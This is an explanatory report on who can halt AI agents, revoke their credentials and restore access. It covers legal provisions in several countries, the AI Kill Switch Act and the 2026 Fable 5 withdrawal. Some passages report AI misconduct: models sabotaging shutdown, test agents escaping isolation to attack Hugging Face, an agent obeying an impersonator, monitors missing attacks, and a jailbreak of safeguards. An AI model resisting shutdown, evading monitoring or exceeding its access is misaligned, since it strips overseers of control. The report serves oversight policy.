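# Who should be able to shut down AI systems and revoke their credentials, and what changes when several parties must agree

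## What does it mean to have the power to halt an AI system, revoke its credentials or restore its access?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, buying goods or editing files, without a person approving each step. Few agents depend on a single owner. Different organisations may control the program that runs the agent, the model behind it, the machines both run on and the accounts the agent uses. Different organisations may also hold the powers to stop the agent, to cancel its keys and passwords, and to restore its access afterwards.

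Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to buy stock. A software firm wrote the agent's program and runs it on a server rented from a cloud company. At each step, the program sends a request to a large language model owned by another firm and receives a text reply, such as an instruction to order forty cases from a particular supplier. The program then places the order through the wholesaler's email, bank and purchasing accounts. If the agent begins to buy far too much, each of these parties can intervene, though none can recall goods that have already shipped. The wholesaler can lock the agent out of its accounts, but the program will keep running and may find another way to reach the supplier. The software firm can shut the program down. The cloud company can switch off the server, along with anything else the software firm keeps there. The model's owner can stop responding to requests, but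 unless it can single out this customer, it will cut off every agent the software firm operates.

A halt stops all or part of an AI system from running or answering requests. A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets an AI system or its user reach a model, tool or service, and revocation makes a credential invalid before it would have expired. Reissue means granting new credentials, or otherwise restoring access, after a halt or revocation. Halting and revocation have different effects, although an agent that has lost the key to its model is about as useless as one that someone has switched off. If a halted program's credentials still work, it regains all its access when someone restarts it. A program that has lost its credentials may still be running and have time to try others. Revocation also doesn't take effect at every service at once, and the propagation delay is the time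 until all of them reject the credential.

Credentials matter because a model cannot do anything by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. If someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program sends the email because it has access to the account. Similarly, if a model writes a plan to avoid being switched off, the plan takes effect only if the program executes it. The program is conventional software, which people can stop by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces.

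### Ability, authority and evidence

Politicians and journalists tend to call all of this a "kill switch". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want such switches while it remains unclear who would pull the trigger, what would go off and when that would be justified. Perez takes the phrase apart along similar lines. He asks what anyone is technically able to interrupt, who has the legal or institutional power to interrupt it, what evidence is enough to justify doing so, and whose knowledge counts in weighing that evidence. (His own terms are technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing.)

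In the wholesaler's case, the four are split between different parties. The cloud company can switch off the server, but its contract may give it no say in how much stock a client's customer buys. The clerk at the loading bay can see that too many cases have arrived, which is the best evidence of a problem, but has no password. In a starker example from Perez, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the house is a child with no account.

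One party can have the authority to halt an AI system while another has the ability to do it, as when a regulator orders a firm to use a control that the firm maintains. California's proposals of November 2026, which are not yet law, would divide the two this way. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists one recommendation that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown and a separate one that would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can carry out a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans lose control.

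The missing element seems to depend on the kind of system. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and kept 1,213 of them. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of those. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms (deepfakes, fraud, biased risk scores) was mostly legal, because someone could have intervened but no one had clear authority. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical ability to intervene. The 80% may overstate how often nobody intervenes, because a database of harms will tend to leave out systems that someone stopped in time. The difference between kinds of harm is more informative, and it suggests that a new legal power over agents would achieve little unless someone also built the means to use it.

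The means of halting an AI agent or changing its access have to lie outside the agent. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Such set-ups are contrived, and a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios found shutdown resistance in about 16% of cases. Even that rate is too high for a safeguard that depends on the agent's cooperation. Agents can also comply too readily. One deployed agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Something other than the agent should therefore check who sent a stop command and whether that person was entitled to send it.

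A valid credential does not prove that its holder is entitled to act either. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is accountable for it. They are promoting their own registry as the remedy, but the gap exists whether or not one favours that solution.

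### Six places to stop a running agent

Perez counts at least six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. In the table, the "deployer" is the business that puts the agent to work, and the "model provider" is the firm that offers the model to others.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a stop there achieves | What goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | No new output | The program may still carry out instructions it already has |
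| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses a tool or an account | The program may retry, switch tools or take another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | This copy of the program stops | The model still serves everyone else; the program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The program runs on, with tool calls already issued |
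| The compute hardware (the processors under the model) | Chip maker or regulator | The system loses access to processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, so chips already installed keep working |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Equipment on that supply goes dark | Machines elsewhere run on, and effects outside the building remain |

The list is incomplete and does not prescribe an order, but the order of steps matters. Cutting the power first may destroy the logs needed to work out what happened and, presumably, to judge whether the system is fit to return. Perez adds another place to intervene in a footnote. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which were meant to be isolated from one another, communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. About 700 of them later attacked the AI platform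 Hugging Face. Closing that channel would have been a way to break up the group without acting on any individual agent.

Halting an agent at any site does not undo what it has already done in other people's systems, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes reversal in its definition of interruptibility, which requires that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects. That is reasonable for a database, but whoever controls the environment can only ask the supplier to reverse the wholesaler's order of forty cases.

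Because control is so divided, anyone who wants to order a halt must first find out who can carry it out. In *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) use the term "intervention owner" for the party with technical control over a given mechanism, and warn that this may not be the technology's developer or owner. They recommend that officials ask where the incident is coming from, which mechanism or combination of mechanisms would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that the stop has worked. Tracing the origin can take time. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion on its own side without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents.

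### How much to stop

A halt can affect anything from one request to every user of a model. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has built a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the choice for hardware runs from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data centre. A provider can also withdraw a model from all its users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 when it could not sort users by nationality.

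Halts differ in severity as well as in reach. The Singapore Consensus asks developers to provide steps that run from throttling (slowing the agent down) and pausing, through isolation, to full termination. The difference between a pause and a full stop matters because a pause with a time limit can end without anyone deciding that the agent should resume. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a pause saves the agent's state until a stated condition comes true or an optional time limit runs out, and the agent then picks up where it left off. If the reviewers do nothing before the time limit, the agent resumes anyway, so whoever sets the limit exercises part of the power of reissue in advance.

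The ability to halt a specific agent has to be in place before an emergency. A provider that cannot tell one customer's agent from another's can only halt them together, and whoever can order that halt has more reason to hesitate when it would affect more uninvolved people.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Everything so far assumes that the model runs on servers under somebody's control. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but it loses each of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded.

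*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found the April 2025 update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Taking a model off the hosting sites makes it harder to find, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that motivated people can still get it from anyone who stored or rehosted it. Developers can plant watermarks or fingerprints so that others can trace derivatives back to their source, but tracing a copy does not stop it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds these signals harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

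The six sites still exist when a model's weights are public. Each copy needs a server, processors and power, and whoever controls those can switch that copy off. But there is no longer a single point from which one party or a committee could halt every copy. If an agent built on such a model uses credentials to reach other people's services, those credentials can still be revoked. Revocation can't stop someone from running the model locally, because that requires no credential from the developer.

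### One holder or several

A holder is a person or body whose approval counts towards a halt, a revocation or a reissue. Under single-holder control, one approval is enough. Under a k-of-n rule, at least k of the n holders must approve before the action takes effect, and k is called the threshold. If the wholesaler, the software firm and the model provider share the power to halt the purchasing agent, a 1-of-3 rule lets any of them act alone, 2-of-3 requires two to agree, and 3-of-3 gives each a veto. A blocking group is the smallest group of holders whose refusal prevents the action. It has n − k + 1 members, which means three under 1-of-3, two under 2-of-3 and one under 3-of-3. Cryptographic signatures can enforce such a rule, so that a machine acts only once enough approvals have arrived.

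A threshold requires several parties to agree before even one part of the system stops. When control is divided among the six sites, by contrast, each party can stop its own part without asking anyone, though several may each have to act before the whole system stops. If the three firms adopt a 2-of-3 rule but the model provider keeps sole control of its own servers, the provider can still stop answering requests without the others' consent. The voting rule prevents this unilateral withdrawal only if it also governs the controls at the provider's site.

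Under renewal-based authorization, a system may operate only for a set period and stops unless the holders renew its permission, so approvals are needed to keep it running rather than to halt it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should need an "operating license" of this sort. If renewal requires approval from two of three holders, the system halts when two refuse or simply fail to respond. Perez thinks the idea is promising but notes that its value depends on who decides on renewal and on what evidence.

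Any of these rules can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful halt is one that the facts did not justify, whether someone made it in error or in bad faith. A missed halt is a justified one that the holders did not approve or that came too late. Perez finds both in the use of the red stop button on an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had long worried about wrongful halts. It did not advertise its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone.

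A halt can also fail because nobody with the power to order it knows that anything is wrong. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, half of them went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitor reliably caught only eight. Requiring fewer approvals for a halt doesn't help if nobody has noticed the attack. Once there is an alarm, each additional approval required makes it more likely that someone will catch a mistaken or malicious order to halt, but also that someone will refuse a sound one or be asleep. Under renewal, an approver who sleeps past the deadline instead causes a system that was doing no harm to stop.

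## Who holds these powers today?

These powers mostly belong to the companies that build, host or use AI systems, because they control the machines and accounts. Few laws give anyone else the power to halt an AI system. Where a law does let a public body order a halt, that body can usually decide alone but depends on a company to carry out the order.

### Who has stopped AI systems so far

Perez recorded what ended each of the 1,213 incidents in his study, and 241 ended in a stop. Companies and other private bodies chose to make 76 of these stops themselves, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016. Agencies and governments ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and a technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in the other 32.

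Public bodies were responsible for about two in five of the stops, often using powers written for other purposes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The data include that case because flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

The counts are too rough for a difference as small as that between 34 and 32 to mean anything. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit maintains, and Perez dropped those in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents independently and agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the cases he kept. They would have agreed much of the time by chance, because the answer was so often "nothing." Perez settled most of the disagreements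 by rules he had fixed in advance, which counted doubtful cases as stopped. Counting those cases as not stopped raises the share with no stop from 80% to about 86%. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, he changed the answer in five.

The count also leaves out withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not record this as a stop.

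In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology (126 cases) or the authority to require a stop (506 cases) was missing. The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule, which always counted fake images and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Many of the 506 cases therefore reflect the lack of a duty to take down fake content, which has little to do with halting an agent.

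### Developers and cloud operators

A developer that hosts its own model can stop it without asking anyone. The largest developers publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Perez read those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running, so they don't establish who would make that decision or on what grounds.

The companies' safety frameworks deal instead with the stages before a model is deployed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of the three scenarios it sets out about competitors. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company withholds deployment if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August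 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

Microsoft's more general Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closer. Developers must make sure the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it, and must describe how to roll it back and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint. If evidence shows a system is unfit for its purpose, they must remove that use from customer-facing materials and then either close the gap or discontinue the system. These requirements presuppose that someone can interrupt the system, but the standard does not require anyone to ensure this.

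Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even one already on the market, if its systemic risks are not acceptable. Each signatory judges whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

Developers can halt running models and have done so. But a customer or regulator can't tell from the frameworks who inside the company would decide, what evidence would be enough, or how to object.

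Cloud operators have even less written guidance. Perez found no AI law in force that covers their servers, processors or power supply. A cloud operator that wants to stop an agent has to rely on its contracts and general law, and no AI-specific law lets an official order it to stop one.

### The businesses that put AI to work

A business that uses someone else's AI can in principle stop using it, but Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that many banks have not settled who would do so. Banks usually buy their AI from outside suppliers, and older software contracts typically don't give the bank the right to take the system offline. The manager a bank names as responsible may therefore have no real authority, even though the bank must answer to its regulators. A manager who does have the authority may be unwilling to use it if shutting off the AI would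 stop lending or fraud checks and the bank has no tested fallback.

In a survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% said they felt least prepared for either model shutdown procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators. Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey, sells compliance services to banks, and feeling unprepared is weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency. The point about contracts is easier to check, since a bank can read its own. US banking regulators have left the matter to the banks for now. Their model risk guidance, revised in April 2026, is non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI.

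Duffus and May want one named person to hold the power, because in their view a committee tends to stall when speed matters most.

### What the laws provide

Perez also surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, executive measures, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. He looked for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the means of halting. Seven instruments contain at least one of these in binding form, and only three of the seven provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four deal with a service or a particular use.

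The count of seven in forty slightly understates how much law there is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. If they count as one entry, the result is seven in 28. The total also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which nobody would expect to be binding. Perez also left out laws on activities that AI now performs, such as driving. A Texas statute, for example, in effect gives the state a power to stop an AI system, because it requires the state to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is unsafe to operate.

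The table lists the main provisions of the seven laws. The Chinese and Vietnamese entries are based on unofficial translations, and several of the laws Perez counted were not yet in force when he wrote.

| Provision | Who decides | Trigger | What others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | The system does not perform as intended | The provider must build in the stop function |
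| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk | The deployer informs the provider or distributor, and the authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national market surveillance authority | The authority finds a risk | The operator gets a period in which to correct it |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Point (c) names no specific event | The model's provider complies or risks a fine |
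| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of any central administrative agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The recipient complies unless it has good cause not to |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40(3) | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a violation | The operator ceases or corrects the violation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | Developers and providers; also the competent state agency | A serious incident | Deployers and users report it and help to put it right |
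| China, generative AI measures (2023), Article 21 | The relevant regulator | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | The provider suspends the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026), Articles 24 and 30 | The provider; also the regulators | A major security threat (provider); refusal to correct, or serious circumstances (regulators) | The provider keeps the relevant records |
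| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider | A licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output | State or local lawyers may sue a licensee that carries on |

Each of these provisions gives one holder the legal power to halt a system without a second body's consent. A company that refuses a public order breaks the law, but the system keeps running in the meantime.

**The European Union** divides the power most finely. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Article 14 requires the provider to give human overseers a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The deployer chooses the overseers, and no public authority may use the button. Once the duty in Article 26(5) applies, a deployer that sees a risk must suspend its own use without undue delay. But the deployer has little independent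 means of finding a risk, because it monitors the system using the provider's instructions and usually cannot inspect the model. Other customers can also keep using the same system after one deployer suspends its use.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a risk gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and takes measures itself if the operator does not. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, Article 82 lets the authority demand action after consulting another national body. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. This review is the closest EU law comes to a second approval, although it happens after the measure is taken.

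Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies chatbots and agents, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These actors mainly owe one another information. The deployer must tell the provider, and the provider must tell its distributors and other deployers, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. Responsibility can also move away from the party with the controls. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the provider, while the firm that trained the underlying model may still be running that model.

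**Korea** has the most direct public power. The head of any central administrative agency can ask anyone who develops, uses or provides the technology for an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build the means of shutting down, so a valid request may reach a company that cannot carry it out. Perez doubts that such a dispersed power could meet a real emergency, since no particular agency is responsible for preparing for one. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, also lets the minister order an end to a violation, but only after an investigation.

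**Vietnam** assigns the roles more completely than any other country in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. The competent state agency may also require a suspension or recall when it considers this necessary, even if the company has not failed in its own duties. For systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026, a separate transitional power lets the authority demand a suspension because of a risk of serious harm, before any incident.

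**China's** measures mainly concern the content that AI services produce. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can issue warnings, criticise providers and set deadlines. They can suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules for human-like companion services, in force since July 2026, require the provider itself to limit functions or stop the service if it finds a major security threat. Several departments enforce these rules, each within its own remit.

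### The United States

No American law on AI gives a public body the power to halt a running system. A June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release, and that part of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The White House Accord that six companies signed on 29 September recommends controls and audits but, as Perez notes, has no provision on halting systems. When the government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June, it used export controls.

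State laws mostly require reports. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a developer must report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what the authority should then do.

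California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to imposing a duty to revoke access. It requires AI providers to be able to mark content as machine-made. If a firm using a provider's system under licence alters it so that it can no longer add the mark, the provider must revoke that firm's licence within 96 hours of discovering the change, while other firms' licences continue. The firm that altered the system must stop using it.

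### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to fill this gap. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

The bill would apply to few companies. According to Anadolu Agency, it covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to outside users as a hosted service or through a programming interface, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only publishes a model's weights for others to run seems to fall outside that definition. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that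 the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count.

Covered companies would first have to build and maintain controls that let them stop a model from processing requests, cut off users, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the model down entirely. The department could also require them to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

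The government could issue an emergency order only if there were a "covered incident". One kind is loss of control, as when a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring, changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Another is unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time if the government is to order a halt during the incident.

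Under the bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through CISA and "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Those two would have a right to be heard, but neither they nor the company could veto an order, so this would be single-holder control.

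Any order would have to be proportionate to the danger. Officials could limit access, computing power or particular functions before suspending the system or shutting it down. The company would carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where possible and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then check compliance by audit or on-site inspection. Anadolu Agency reports that the department would not get direct access to the company's servers.

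A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and could later appeal to the federal court of appeals in Washington, D.C. The request would not suspend the order. Penalties would run to $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system and could hardly afford to refuse. A company that earns $7.3 billion a year from the system takes in $20 million a day, so the maximum fine would not exceed its revenue from keeping the system on.

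The bill has a large exception for testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Arguably, the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill's wording is unclear on this. The Secretary might therefore have had no power to order a halt in the case that prompted the bill.

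On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. After that he would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where his party will hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill from July, as requiring frontier developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. These duties do not give anyone the power to halt an AI system.

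An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have left the decision to shut down a model with its developer. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to state in advance when they would do so. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill went further than the federal bill by covering training and, in some circumstances, requiring operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability too. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez.

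### Courts

A court can order an AI system halted without any AI-specific law, but only if someone brings a case. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's data, 28 rested on public law, including constitutional and human-rights grounds. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court ordered the São Paulo metro to halt its facial-recognition system. The other 13 came from private claims. A claimant has to notice the harm and have the money to sue, and the system usually keeps running while the court considers the case.

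Courts and regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to destroy face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A 2024 court order made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete models derived from customers' images and banned it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Because models are easy to copy, it is hard for outsiders to confirm that one has been deleted, so both orders rely on the company's sworn statement that it has complied.

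A court can also forbid a company from cutting someone off. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a firm whose software collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court twice upheld the injunction. LinkedIn won more than five years after the dispute began, but it won on the terms of its user agreement, and no court had recognised a general right to exclude such software. Perez expects arguments over whether a website may shut out an AI agent to start from cases like this one.

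### Who may restore access

Perez found no instrument in force that states who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Once any order against a system has ended, whoever controls the system decides by default whether to reissue its credentials.

California's PAUSE Act, a bill on companion chatbots that did not become law, would have settled who holds these powers in one narrow case. If a user credibly expressed a crisis for the second time within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying without waiting for anyone's approval. It could have resumed only after one human moderator, an employee or agent of the company operating it, had reviewed what the user wrote and decided what to do.

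## What happens when one party can withdraw a model alone?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every customer, three days after releasing them. It did so because of a letter from one US government department, which needed nobody else's approval to send it. The government and Anthropic still disagree about whether the facts justified the withdrawal.

### The order of 12 June

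Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations that defend software. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took the findings to administration officials on the Thursday night, and at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

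Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic left them running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) places the 90-minute deadline in the formal direction, but Axios's timeline places it in the earlier phone call. The letter took effect immediately.

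Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the letter's wording in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This covered a user in Beijing, a Canadian on a temporary visa in San Francisco, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Lutnick did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

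Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result, and that they used export law to remove Fable for Americans too, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by removing it for everyone. The 1 p.m. demand to take the models down altogether fits this interpretation. But this is still an inference about motive, and the letter itself required less than a full takedown.

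### What the two sides say about the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's account. He said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government reluctantly imposed the control, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Digital Today adds that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings, that the administration judged the evidence sufficient, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making the wrong decision. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports.

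In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with the report's contents.

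In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic also denies that the company refused to resolve the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking recalls the company insisting at the outset that there was no real issue. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic first dismissed the report and then offered to work on it, but no public evidence shows whether that happened.

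The comparison with other models is the best public evidence on either side, because it is a specific claim about models that outsiders can use. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they measure only what Amazon's technique got out of Fable. Officials also had to consider what a better technique might get out of it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it expects people to find more jailbreaks. Someone who had just seen the safeguards fail once could reasonably worry about that.

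When a congresswoman asked who had done the government's analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Anthropic says researchers from that unit later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view fairly, it is hard to see how the unit's work supported the claim of an emergency.

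Officials also gave two different reasons for the order, which imply different conditions for ending it. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix a flaw. Another official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first harden its own national security systems. A patch from Anthropic would address the flaw but not the vulnerabilities in an agency's own software that a capable model could find.

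### A return in stages

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt anyone from the licence requirement for Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government was relying on who the users were for protection. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July and said it would re-enable access through the large cloud companies as quickly as possible.

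Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

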